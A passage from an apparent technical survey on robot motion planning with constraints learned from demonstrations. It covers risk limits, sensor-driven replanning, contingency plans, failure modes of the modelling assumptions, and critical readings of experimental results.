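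Eleven safe plans are weak evidence for such a limit. If the plans were independent and each were safe with probability 0.76, all 11 would be safe about 5 per cent of the time. The plans also weren't independent, because the five car plans shared one learned constraint and one true hillside, and the six quadrotor plans shared one tree. The stated probability refers to constraints drawn from the Gaussian process, so a direct test would need many different true constraints, as in the payload experiment.

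The guarantee also assumes that the true constraint is a typical draw from the process, which favours smooth functions. Around the two boxes, the learned constraint showed ripples that the real one didn't have. The method also assumes that the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal.

A risk limit of zero isn't possible with this model because a Gaussian distribution gives some probability to every value. Even states that the expert visited aren't certain to be allowed. Chou and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes demonstrated states towards the safe side by a chosen number of standard deviations. With an assumed shape, by contrast, the path under the box in the room has zero risk if the shape is right.

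Qiu and colleagues' active learning method could make risk limits less restrictive by reducing the Gaussian process's uncertainty, but they did not test it with a planner.

### What the probability refers to

Two planners from 2026 also guarantee a minimum probability of success, but the uncertainty is in the robot's motion. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) considers robots with linear dynamics and random disturbances, and learns about the disturbances from recorded trajectories. The user sets a minimum safety probability and a separate confidence level. The chance constraints have to hold only at each step, but the confidence has to hold over the entire trajectory. Disturbances can differ from run to run, so repeating a safe plan can bring new risk, unlike with a fixed box.

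In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026), the robot has only an approximate model of its own motion. The planner should succeed with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over planning problems drawn from an unknown distribution. This average can hide a high failure rate on some types of problem. If the robot always crashes in narrow passages, which make up 5 per cent of the problems, and succeeds on all the others, the planner still meets a failure limit of α = 10 per cent. But a user who sends the robot only into narrow passages would see it crash every time.

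A belief over constraints can be used to estimate the risk of a particular path, such as 25 per cent for the crossing at y = 9. But the accuracy of that estimate depends on the prior, whereas a guarantee over planning problems can be based on a sample of real problems, as long as future ones come from the same distribution.

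## Revising the plan as sensors reveal the constraint

A robot that crosses the undecided column at y = 10 without sensors hits the box one time in eight. If it can feel or see the box, it can turn back and try another route. In their 2020 paper on uncertainty-aware planning, Chou and colleagues built a policy that repeats five steps until the robot reaches the goal:

1. Plan a path under the current belief.
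2. Follow the path and record which states turn out to be allowed or forbidden.
3. Delete from the consistent set F every θ that disagrees with these records.
4. Rescale the belief so that the remaining probability adds up to one.
5. Replan, and switch to the new path if the old one is now unsafe or costs more than necessary.

The formula for the belief stays the same, but F now contains only the values that agree with every reading so far.

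Suppose the robot in the room tries the straight line at y = 8 and finds it blocked at x = 4. The top of the box must be above 8, so F shrinks from the interval between 3 and 11 to the interval between 8 and 11. Under a uniform belief, the probability that a crossing at y = 10 is safe falls from 0.875 to (10 − 8)/(11 − 8), or 2/3. If the robot had crossed at y = 8, everything above that line would be certified for later trips too.

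The learner doesn't have to solve the KKT conditions again after a sensor reading, because every θ in F is already consistent with the demonstrations. If all readings are correct, the true θ stays in F and the certified region remains conservative as it grows. But the update never restores a deleted θ, so one false reading can permanently remove the true θ.

### Exact, ranged and ambiguous readings

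When a bump sensor registers a contact at a known state p, the learner keeps only the values of θ with g(p, θ) > 0. A laser scan gives many such conditions at once, one for each point it shows to be free or occupied.

Contact is harder to interpret when the robot doesn't know which part of it touched something. An arm may notice only that the torque at one joint has exceeded a limit, so the contact could be anywhere beyond that joint. Chou and colleagues sample a set C of points on that part of the arm's surface and require that at least one of them be forbidden:

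g(p, θ) > 0 for some p in C

Suppose the robot in the room carries a vertical rod that covers heights from 7 to 9, and the rod touches the left side of the box. Any box with its top above 7 would explain the contact, so the learner can delete only candidate heights up to 7. If it knew that the upper end of the rod had touched the box, it could delete those up to 9. Treating every point on the rod as forbidden would also delete candidates up to 9, including the true value if the top is at h = 8.

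Ambiguity also makes the update much slower. In 2020, a laser scan with 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds to process, while a contact with 300 possible points took 30 minutes. At least one of the 300 points must be forbidden, but any combination of them could be, so the solver needs 0-or-1 variables to represent the choice. Chou and colleagues suggest studying how few points would be enough. Using fewer would be faster, but if the sample leaves out the point that made contact, the requirement that at least one sampled point is forbidden may be false, and the solver may then rule out the true constraint.

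A sensor reading in one place can also reveal what is allowed far away. In the 2020 example with a curved boundary, the planner's first path carried a small risk of collision at one point. A collision there would have ruled out any obstacle on the opposite side, because only obstacles confined to the near side could explain it. The planner's backup path for that case violated none of the constraints sampled from the updated belief.

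### Preparing for surprises

A robot can avoid long pauses by computing contingency plans before it sets off. If it changes course only when its current plan proves unsafe, these plans need to branch only at undecided states, because a certified state can't turn out to be forbidden.

Some undecided states don't need a branch either. When the robot crosses at y = 10, every state between x = 4 and x = 6 is undecided, but they all depend only on h. If the first is allowed, h is at most 10, so the rest are allowed too. One contingency plan at the left edge is enough. Chou and colleagues give a similar example with two undecided states, A and B. No consistent box allows A but forbids B, so the planner skips that case.

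To keep the tree of plans finite, Chou and colleagues limit its depth and replace the continuous range of possible sensor readings with a grid. In the quadrotor maze, they prepared four plans for the gap near the top, three for a partly blocked passage and one for a completely blocked one. Extracting the consistent set took 1 second and planning took 1 minute. In the test with the unknown payload, extraction took 3.3 seconds and planning took 1.1 seconds. Chou and colleagues also assume that the robot meets no obstacle outside its model. Otherwise any state on the path could be forbidden, and the robot would have to replan during the task.

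*Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) reduces this work by reusing branches. Its planner splits the belief according to the contacts the robot might feel. Once it has connected one of the resulting beliefs to the goal, other branches can end at that belief. In the room, a contingency plan from (4, 10) only has to reach (4, 2), where it joins the certified route.

A robot that replans as it moves also has to decide how much of its path to change. *Belief-Overlap Partial Inversion* (2026) considers a humanoid robot whose estimates change while it manoeuvres a cart. Replanning the whole path after every noisy estimate disturbs the motion the controller is following, but keeping the old path can commit the robot to a route its measurements no longer support. The method uses the overlap between the old and new beliefs to determine how much of the path to regenerate.

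### A crossing with a way back

In the open room, suppose the robot first tries to cross at y = 10. With probability 0.875 it gets across, and its path has length 9.21. Otherwise the box reaches the ceiling, and the robot discovers this when it arrives at (4, 10). It then goes down the side of the box, under it and on to the goal:

3.61 + 8 + 2 + 6.71 = 20.31 (adding the unrounded lengths)

The expected length is

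0.875 × 9.21 + 0.125 × 20.31 = 10.60

The certified path is 15.42 units long. Trying the crossing first saves 4.82 units on average, but when the crossing fails, the robot travels 4.89 units further than it would on the certified path.

The robot could also start with the straight line at y = 8, try y = 10 if that fails, and go under the box as a last resort. Alternatively, with a range sensor that reaches 2 units, it would see the obstruction from (2.34, 8.89) and turn back early, shortening the failed attempt from 20.31 to 17.40.

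| Policy | Expected length | Expected bumps |
|---|---|---|
| Go under the box | 15.42 | 0 |
| Try y = 10, then go under | 10.60 | 0.125 |
| Try y = 8, then y = 10, then go under | 10.36 | 0.5 |
| Try y = 10 with a range sensor, then go under | 10.24 | 0 |

Starting at y = 8 gives a slightly shorter average path than starting at y = 10, but four times as many bumps. Starting at y = 8 is therefore better only if each bump counts as less than about 0.62 units of travel. The rule of minimising cost divided by safety probability selects y = 10 first, so it doesn't always give the shortest average path when the robot can turn back.

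These averages assume that a bump doesn't destroy the robot and that it has another route to the goal. If contact does destroy the robot, the 0.125 becomes the probability of losing it. If a wall fills the lower passage, the 0.125 becomes the probability that the robot fails to reach the goal, because no allowed path exists.

### Stopping before contact

A bump sensor reveals a forbidden state only after the robot has hit something there. This is acceptable for a slow arm touching a shelf. *Motion Planning for Collision-resilient Mobile Robots in Obstacle-cluttered Unknown Environments* (2020) even cites work in which collisions helped robots sense their surroundings and change direction quickly. A robot that can't survive a collision needs a sensor that detects obstacles from a distance, and it must move slowly enough to react.

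Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, named the states from which a robot will eventually collide whatever it does. A textbook passage, *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, 2 metres from a wall. Even braking at 10 metres per second squared, it would need about 39 metres to stop. At low speed, the set of inevitable collision states is roughly the obstacle itself, but it grows rapidly with speed.

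The exact set is hard to compute. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations are either too cautious or don't guarantee safety. Chou and colleagues avoided computing it for the quadrotor in the maze. Instead, they made the planner show, for every undecided state on a path, that the quadrotor could see the state and stop in time. Each such state had to meet three conditions:

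- It lies within the laser scanner's range of 2 metres from an earlier state on the path.
- No other obstacle can block the view. The planner checks ten points on the line of sight, and each must satisfy every possible constraint except the one that makes the state undecided.
- Two time steps before the state, the quadrotor can begin a braking manoeuvre that brings it to rest without violating any consistent constraint.

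The planner computed the braking manoeuvres together with the path. If the scanner showed that the gap was free, the quadrotor flew on. Otherwise it could stop and switch to a contingency plan. This let it use undecided space without risking a collision under the model. However, the model treated the vehicle as a point that can accelerate in any direction, whereas a real quadrotor has to tilt first. A real flight would need an extra margin for that delay.

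The sensor's reach also limits the robot's speed. With the brakes from the earlier example, a robot that sees 2 units ahead can travel at up to 2 units per second. If it takes half a second to process a reading, the limit drops to 1.56, because the robot keeps moving during the delay. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) gives a minimum sensing range for robots among moving obstacles:

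range ≥ (t_f + t_plan) × v_rel + 2ε

Here t_plan is the time the robot takes to plan, t_f is the duration of the new plan, v_rel is the relative speed of robot and obstacle, and ε is an error margin. A robot that plans slowly must therefore see farther, which is another reason to prepare contingency plans in advance.

A constraint learned from demonstrations may already include inevitable collision states. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that an expert who avoids only the forbidden states has the same optimal policies as one who avoids every state from which failure is inevitable, because a safe trajectory can't pass through either set. The paper also proves that, under idealised conditions, a common way of learning a single constraint recovers the larger set. That set depends on how well the demonstrator's vehicle can brake and steer, so a robot with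 weaker brakes has to avoid more states. A range sensor measures the obstacle itself, so even when it shows that a position is free, the robot can't assume that passing through at full speed is safe.

### The arm and the shelf

In 2020, Chou and colleagues tested the whole loop with ambiguous contact, using a seven-joint arm that had to move from below a shelf to above it. Two demonstrations had partly revealed the shelf, which the learner modelled as one box with six unknown numbers. The planner sampled 100 possible constraints from the belief and searched a network of 5,000 arm positions, using the method that penalises edges likely to be blocked.

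The first plan swung the arm around the undecided part of the shelf, but the arm hit a box on the lower shelf that wasn't in the model. The contact sensor showed only that some point on the hand had touched something. The learner recorded 300 possible contact points and the free space the arm had already moved through. No single box could fit all the evidence, so the learner switched to two boxes with twelve unknown numbers. The next plan kept the arm further from the shelf and reached the goal.

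Chou and colleagues compared the total movement of the joints with that of two other planners:

| Planner | Path cost (radians) |
|---|---|
| With demonstrations and the box assumption | 8.19 |
| Without either | 18.24 |
| Optimistic | 143.31 |

The second planner divided the space into small cells and kept track of which cells could explain each contact. It had to bump into the shelf several times to find where the shelf was, because a contact gave no information about cells the arm hadn't touched. The optimistic planner removed only the exact movement that had failed and then tried the next best one, which often hit the same obstacle from almost the same position.

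The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of the box assumption, because the second planner had neither. A planner with the box assumption but no demonstrations would show how much the demonstrations contributed. The figures also come from only one shelf layout. In a second run, with imperfect human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, the arm again hit the unmodelled box once before reaching the goal, with a trajectory cost of 7.78 radians.

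Path cost also excludes computing time. Extracting the consistent set took 20 minutes, planning 5 to 20 minutes, and processing a contact 30 minutes. Chou and colleagues expected that precomputing the space swept by each arm movement would cut planning to about 15 seconds. That wouldn't speed up contact processing, so a robot in a kitchen would still have to wait half an hour after each contact.

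### Contact and corrections in later work

The later methods below use parts of this loop, but none starts with the constraints that fit a set of demonstrations and then deletes those that the robot's sensors contradict.

The closest to the shelf experiment is the work of Saleem, Yuan and Likhachev (2025), in *A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind*, on a real arm that can't see its surroundings. When the arm touches something, it retreats to its previous position, updates its map and replans. Contact detection is reliable, but the estimated location was within 4 centimetres of the true one only 73 per cent of the time. The planner therefore also stores a set κ of all the cells that could explain the contact, at least one of which must be occupied. If a new movement e sweeps through the cells S(e), its estimated probability of a collision due to κ is

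|S(e) ∩ κ| / |κ|

A movement through 30 of 300 possible cells therefore has a 10 per cent risk, and one through all 300 is certain to hit something. This calculation takes much less computation than testing every combination of occupied cells, but it ignores the shapes that obstacles usually have. Saleem and colleagues add that information with a neural network, trained on simulated scenes, that predicts how an obstacle continues beyond the point of contact, for example that a pipe probably spans the whole cabinet.

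The network can be wrong, so its predictions make paths more expensive but never rule them out. The planner excludes a movement only if the arm has already tried it and failed, or if it would sweep through every cell in one of the sets. It therefore never discards a workable path because of a bad guess. In simulation, over 200 random problems, this combination worked better than either part alone:

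| Planner | Reaching a valve behind pipes | Reaching into a shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Contact sets only | 83% | 52% |
| Predicted map only | 82% | 89% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

The planner that used only the predicted map treated cells as blocked when the network was confident enough, and sometimes wrongly concluded that no path existed. A learner that deletes constraints because of a false assumption about their shape could make the same mistake.

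On the real arm, the combined planner averaged 138.0 seconds on the shelf task, against 407.5 seconds with contact sets alone, and 175.9 seconds on the valve task, against 360.4. These averages cover 20 runs per task and include computing time. On the shelf task, planning, prediction and locating contacts together took about 24 seconds, so updates after ambiguous contact no longer have to take half an hour. However, the planner gains this speed by giving up the exact set of consistent constraints, and the arm still has to find obstacles by touching them.

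*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Discrete-Time Gaussian Process Mixtures for Robot Policy Learning* (2025) does learn from demonstrations, but it updates the policy rather than a belief about a constraint that the expert obeyed. It learns several ways of carrying out a task and changes their probabilities when new evidence arrives. If the robot could grasp an object from two sides but one is out of reach, the policy shifts towards the other. The method can also steer around new obstacles.

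Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use human corrections to delete constraints during execution. The robot starts without demonstrations, using a box of possible values for the constraint's parameters, and plans with a value near the middle of the set that remains. When a person pushes it in some direction, the robot deletes the values under which that push would not make its plan better or safer. It also deletes those that forbid the current plan, on the assumption that people intervene before the robot does anything unsafe. With r unknown parameters, each correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume.

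In 50 runs on a simulated pendulum with two unknown parameters, Xie and colleagues' method needed an average of 11.8 simulated corrections, and each update took less than 30 milliseconds. A method that also used the strength of the corrections needed an average of 240. Like a range sensor, a watchful person can warn the robot before it violates the constraint. But the robot plans with a single value for the unknown parameters between corrections, so its safety depends on the person noticing the danger in time or pressing the emergency stop.

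*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to inspect plans and correct unsafe ones. Corrections that pass a check can add new rules to the robot's list of constraints and help train the model during deployment. This lets the robot learn rules that no bump or laser scan would reveal, such as not carrying a hot pan over someone's lap. But a mistaken correction that passes the check could also become a rule for later tasks.

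## Testing the assumptions behind the guarantee

A path through the certified region is guaranteed safe only if four conditions hold:

- The true constraint has the assumed form.
- The demonstrator never violated it, and was as close to optimal as the learner assumes.
- The recorded states are accurate.
- The robot follows its plan.

If one of the assumptions fails, a state may be forbidden even when the solver has correctly proved that no constraint consistent with the demonstrations forbids it. Some failures produce a contradiction that the learner can detect, but others leave the data looking consistent.

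### When the assumed form is wrong

In the 2020 shelf experiment by Chou and colleagues, the failure was easy to see, but only after the arm had hit an unmodelled box. No single box could fit all the data, so the consistent set F was empty and the learner added a second box. If the obstacle had stood right beside the shelf, a slightly larger box might have fit the data, and the failure might have gone unnoticed.

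A form that is too simple may also cause no contradiction. Suppose the room contains a second box, with x from 7 to 8 and y from 5 to 9. The demonstration at y = 2.5 passes below it, so a single box still explains every turn in the path. The learner certifies everything to the right of x = 6, including the second box, and the certified route from (6, 2) to (9, 8) hits that box at (7.5, 5).

A simpler form offers fewer possible counterexamples, so a large certified region is no evidence that the form is right.

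Assuming too few boxes can also make allowed states look forbidden. In a 2019 counterexample by Chou and colleagues, the forbidden set needs at least two boxes but the learner uses one. Once the demonstrations show that two particular points are forbidden, the learner marks the smallest box around both as forbidden, although part of it is free. A later demonstration through the free part would reveal this mistake. The opposite mistake, certifying a forbidden state as safe, is harder to detect because safe demonstrations never enter that state. Only an expert visibly steering around the state, or a collision there, would reveal it.

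A stable number of boxes doesn't show that the form is adequate either. For the diagonal "I", which no finite number of upright boxes can match, the 2019 method needed 3, 5, 6 and 6 boxes after one, two, three and four demonstrations.

Comparing how well different forms fit is also a fragile test. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* describes a simulated knot-tying task with three candidate sequences of constraints. The method chose the correct sequence, but that sequence's violation of the KKT conditions was only 0.7 per cent smaller than the runner-up's. Slightly noisier data might have reversed the ranking.

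If allowing extra boxes leaves too little of the region certified, the evidence has to come from outside the demonstrations, such as from a person's count of the obstacles or a range scan of the planned route.

### When the demonstrator is unsafe or suboptimal

Suppose the top of the box is at h = 9.2, and an operator moves the robot across at y = 9 without noticing that it scrapes the box. The learner rules out every height above 9, including the true one, and certifies the strip where the scrape happened as safe. The recorded path doesn't reveal the mistake, but a contact or torque sensor running during the demonstration would.

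Suboptimal demonstrations cause a different problem. The proof that certified states are allowed starts from the fact that the true θ satisfies the KKT conditions exactly, and an imperfect path breaks that step. In 2020, Chou and colleagues dealt with such paths by looking for the θ and multipliers that minimise

Σ (stationarity error + complementarity error), added up over the demonstrations

The stationarity error measures how far the gradients of the cost and the constraints are from balancing. The complementarity error measures how much a constraint seems to influence the path where the path doesn't touch it. The θ with the smallest total error best fits the imperfect path, but it may not be the true θ.

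The learner could instead keep every θ whose total error is at most some tolerance τ. This would restore the proof if τ were at least as large as the error under the true θ, but that error is hard to predict. Suppose that shifting a path by a distance d from the best one adds kd²/2 to its cost. The gradient there is kd, so an extra cost of e corresponds to a gradient of √(2ke). If k is 100 times larger, the same extra cost produces ten times the gradient, and so ten times the error. Knowing that an expert is within 5 per cent of the optimum is therefore not enough to set τ. This is why Chou and colleagues consider conservativeness hard to guarantee in such cases.

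A small error doesn't prove that the demonstration was good, either. Suppose an expert in the room goes from (0.5, 5) to (3.5, 5) and swerves for no reason, turning at (1.5, 4.8) and (2.5, 4.8). This is the shortest path under a box with its lower corners at those two points. A learner that has only this demonstration and assumes one box will put the box there. It then certifies everything to the right of x = 2.5, including the real box, and the KKT conditions hold with zero error. The original demonstration at y = 2.5 would reveal the problem, because no single box explains both detours.

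If the user can limit how suboptimal the expert is, the 2019 method of Chou and colleagues offers another remedy. Suppose a demonstration costs c, and its cost is at most a factor of 1 + δ above the lowest possible. Then an alternative path must contain a forbidden state if it costs less than

c / (1 + δ)

In the room, the demonstrated path has length 8.08 and the straight line through the box has length 8. With δ at 5 per cent, the threshold is 7.70, which is shorter than any path from start to goal, so the demonstration as a whole no longer provides evidence of a box. It provides evidence only if the expert's path is known to be within about 1 per cent of the shortest path's length.

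In 2019, Chou and colleagues used five human demonstrations to learn limits on the position and tilt of a robot arm's hand. They counted an alternative motion as forbidden only if it cost less than 90 per cent of the demonstration. With few demonstrations, the learner still marked some allowed tilts as forbidden, partly because nobody knew exactly how suboptimal the demonstrations were. The fifth demonstration removed most of this error. The certified-safe region was less vulnerable to suboptimal demonstrations because the allowed set was a box, and certifying the smallest box around the demonstrated states requires only that the demonstrations be safe.

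An expert can also look suboptimal because the learner has assumed the wrong cost. In a test with a simulated car, the keypoint method could combine three possible costs: squared movement of the keypoints, distance from the goal and path length. It gave nearly all the weight to squared movement, the cost it normally assumes. The error in the learned clearance was 0.012, compared with 0.011 when the cost was fixed in advance.

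### When measurements and motion are inaccurate

If a camera always places everything 0.1 units too far to the right, the learned box and the robot's measured position shift together, and the error cancels out. Errors don't cancel if someone moves the camera between the demonstration and the task, or if they are random, so the planner needs a margin.

The keypoint method, published in 2026, has margins for errors in both perception and motion. It learns from video with colour and depth. Software tracks selected points on the objects, called keypoints, and the centre of each object. A neural network learns how these points move in response to the robot's controls. The method then uses relaxed KKT conditions to learn limits on distances and angles. If a keypoint is at distance d from an obstacle's centre, the distance constraint is

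ρ − d² ≤ 0

where ρ is the square of the required clearance. The error bound assumes that a demonstration touches the limit, so that ρ equals d² at some demonstrated state. For a single distance constraint, the argument has three steps:

1. If each keypoint is within ε_k of its true position and each centre is within ε_c, the measured distance d̂ is wrong by at most r = ε_k + ε_c.
2. The squared distance is then wrong by at most |d̂ − d| (d̂ + d) ≤ r(2d̂ + r).
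3. The learned motion model adds a further error. If its derivatives are wrong by at most ε_f, the balance in the KKT conditions changes by at most ε_f ν, where ν limits the size of the multipliers. A sensitivity constant κ converts this into a change in ρ.

Together, these steps give

error in ρ ≤ 2d̂r + r² + κ ε_f ν

Angles are more sensitive to perception errors, because a small shift in either of two nearby keypoints can noticeably turn the line between them. The method stores a tilt limit as the squared cosine of the angle. If two keypoints are ℓ apart, perception errors can change this value by up to 2ε_k / (ℓ − 2ε_k). With errors of 5 millimetres and keypoints 10 centimetres apart, the change can reach 0.11, enough to turn a true limit of 30 degrees into 37.

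The bound is on the difference between the learned limit and the limit the method would have recovered from perfect data, and even that limit may differ from the true one. The bound assumes that the cost is known, that the errors don't change which constraints are active, and that the same demonstrated state still determines each limit.

In a worked example with a rope, the researchers added perception errors of up to 5 millimetres to the positions of the keypoints and the obstacle's centre. At a measured distance of 38 centimetres, these errors account for 0.0077 square metres of the bound. The researchers didn't have the true constants for the motion model, so they used illustrative values, which added 0.0020 square metres. The total margin raises the required clearance from 38.0 to 39.3 centimetres. The paper also reports that the learned clearance in the rope task was about 3 centimetres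 from the true one. If that error was on the unsafe side, the 1.3-centimetre margin would not cover it.

A separate margin covers drift while the robot carries out the plan. The method estimates the largest error in a one-step prediction from data that it did not use for training. It then calculates how far the robot could drift by each time step t while a feedback controller corrects its motion. Calling this distance r_t, the plan must satisfy

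planned distance at time t ≥ learned clearance + r_t

In the rope example, the learned clearance on the right already includes the margin for learning errors. The drift margin is too small if the robot enters a situation where its model is less accurate than it was on the held-out data.

Both margins surround a single recovered constraint rather than every constraint that fits the demonstrations. For example, a learner in the room that picked h = 3 and added a margin of 0.5 would cross the column at y = 3.5, although the demonstration fits any height up to 11.

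The researchers also tested how noise affects the learned clearance in the car task, with ten random trials at each noise level. The error was 1.5 centimetres with 1 centimetre of noise in each coordinate, 7.4 with 5, 12.2 with 10, and 19.1 with 20. These errors seem to be changes from the noise-free result, because the error without noise was reported as zero even though the same task had an error of 1.1 centimetres against the true clearance.

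These averages don't show whether the learned clearance was too large or too small. A clearance that is too small is more dangerous, and noise probably makes that error more likely. The learned clearance can't exceed the smallest measured distance in the demonstrations, and the smallest of many noisy measurements tends to be too small. In another test, with exact equations of motion but keypoints taken from video, the method recovered a clearance of 57.2 centimetres when the true one was 58.8.

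Missing data did less harm. When the researchers randomly removed half the observations from a real car demonstration and interpolated the gaps, the learned clearances changed by at most 0.9 centimetres.

### Results of the keypoint experiments

The researchers compared their method with three others that use keypoints. K-VIL imitates the demonstrated movements, ReKep has a vision-language model write the constraints, and MBIRL learns a cost without hard constraints. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated trials with the car, 1,000 with an arm carrying a cup, and 100 with two arms moving a rope past an obstacle.

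| Task | Method | Kept the learned constraint | Avoided the real obstacle | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Keypoint method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car | K-VIL | 18.4% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Car | ReKep | 0% | 60.8% | 100% |
| Car | MBIRL | 0% | 7.0% | 100% |
| Arm | Keypoint method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Arm | K-VIL | 63.5% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Arm | ReKep | 64.9% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Arm | MBIRL | 0.3% | 2.1% | 100% |
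| Rope | Keypoint method | 95% | 92% | 100% |
| Rope | ReKep | 19% | 24% | 100% |
| Rope | MBIRL | 38% | 82% | 0% |

The column for the learned constraint favours the keypoint method, because its planner enforces that constraint as a hard limit and the other methods never received it. If the learned clearance were twice as large as necessary, the keypoint method could still score 100 per cent, and the other methods would score even lower. In the car task, the learned clearance was close to the demonstrator's true clearance, so the score has some value there. Scoring every method against the true clearance would be fairer.

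Avoiding the real obstacle is a better basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on what any method learned. By this measure, the car test shows little difference between the keypoint method, which had no collisions, and K-VIL, which had three in 1,000 trials. If the two were equally safe, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three collisions were K-VIL's. The arm test gives clearer evidence, with 29 failures for K-VIL, 23 for ReKep and none for the keypoint method.

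A thousand trials without a collision would be unlikely if the true failure rate were above 0.3 per cent. However, the trials for each task appear to share one learned constraint. They thoroughly test planning with that constraint, but they don't measure how often the method would learn a bad one from new demonstrations.

In the rope task, the keypoint method failed to avoid the obstacle in about eight of 100 trials but broke its learned clearance constraint in only about five. So in at least three trials, the rope satisfied the constraint and still failed to avoid the obstacle. A larger margin for drift would not address the cause of those failures, because the learned constraint allowed the motion.

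On real robots, the method succeeded in all five trials of each task with the car, the arm, cup pouring and hammer placing, and in all six with the rope. Five successes are weak evidence of reliability on any one task, because a method that fails 45 per cent of the time would still succeed in all five trials about one time in 20. Even if all 26 trials had the same failure rate, a rate as high as 11 per cent would produce 26 successes about equally often.

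### Checks before relying on a certified region

A user can run the following checks before letting a robot plan with a certified region:

1. Leave out one demonstration at a time and learn from the rest. If the omitted path enters the certified-unsafe region, either the assumed form is wrong or one of the demonstrations is worse than the learner assumes. Passing this check says little about states certified as safe, because the omitted path is supposed to be safe too.
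2. Hide a known obstacle from the learner. If the learner certifies any part of that obstacle as safe, the same could happen with an obstacle nobody knows about.
3. Allow one more box and query the planned route again. Any state that loses its certificate was certified only because of the assumed number of boxes, so a person or a range sensor should inspect it.
4. Measure the demonstrators' errors. Ask the same people to demonstrate around an obstacle whose position is known, calculate the KKT error of each demonstration under the true constraint, and use the largest as the tolerance τ. If later demonstrations are of the same kind, a new one exceeds the largest of n errors with probability 1/(n + 1). For five new demonstrations, the chance that at least one does so is at most 5/(n + 1), so keeping it to 5 per cent takes 99 test demonstrations.
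5. Measure perception and tracking errors separately, shrink the stored boxes by their sum, and check again that the boxes connect the start and the goal. In the room, a margin of 0.3 narrows the passage under the box from 2 units to 1.4.
6. Test the plans on a harmless copy of the task, such as one with foam obstacles, and count violations of the true constraint. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 independent trials without a failure.
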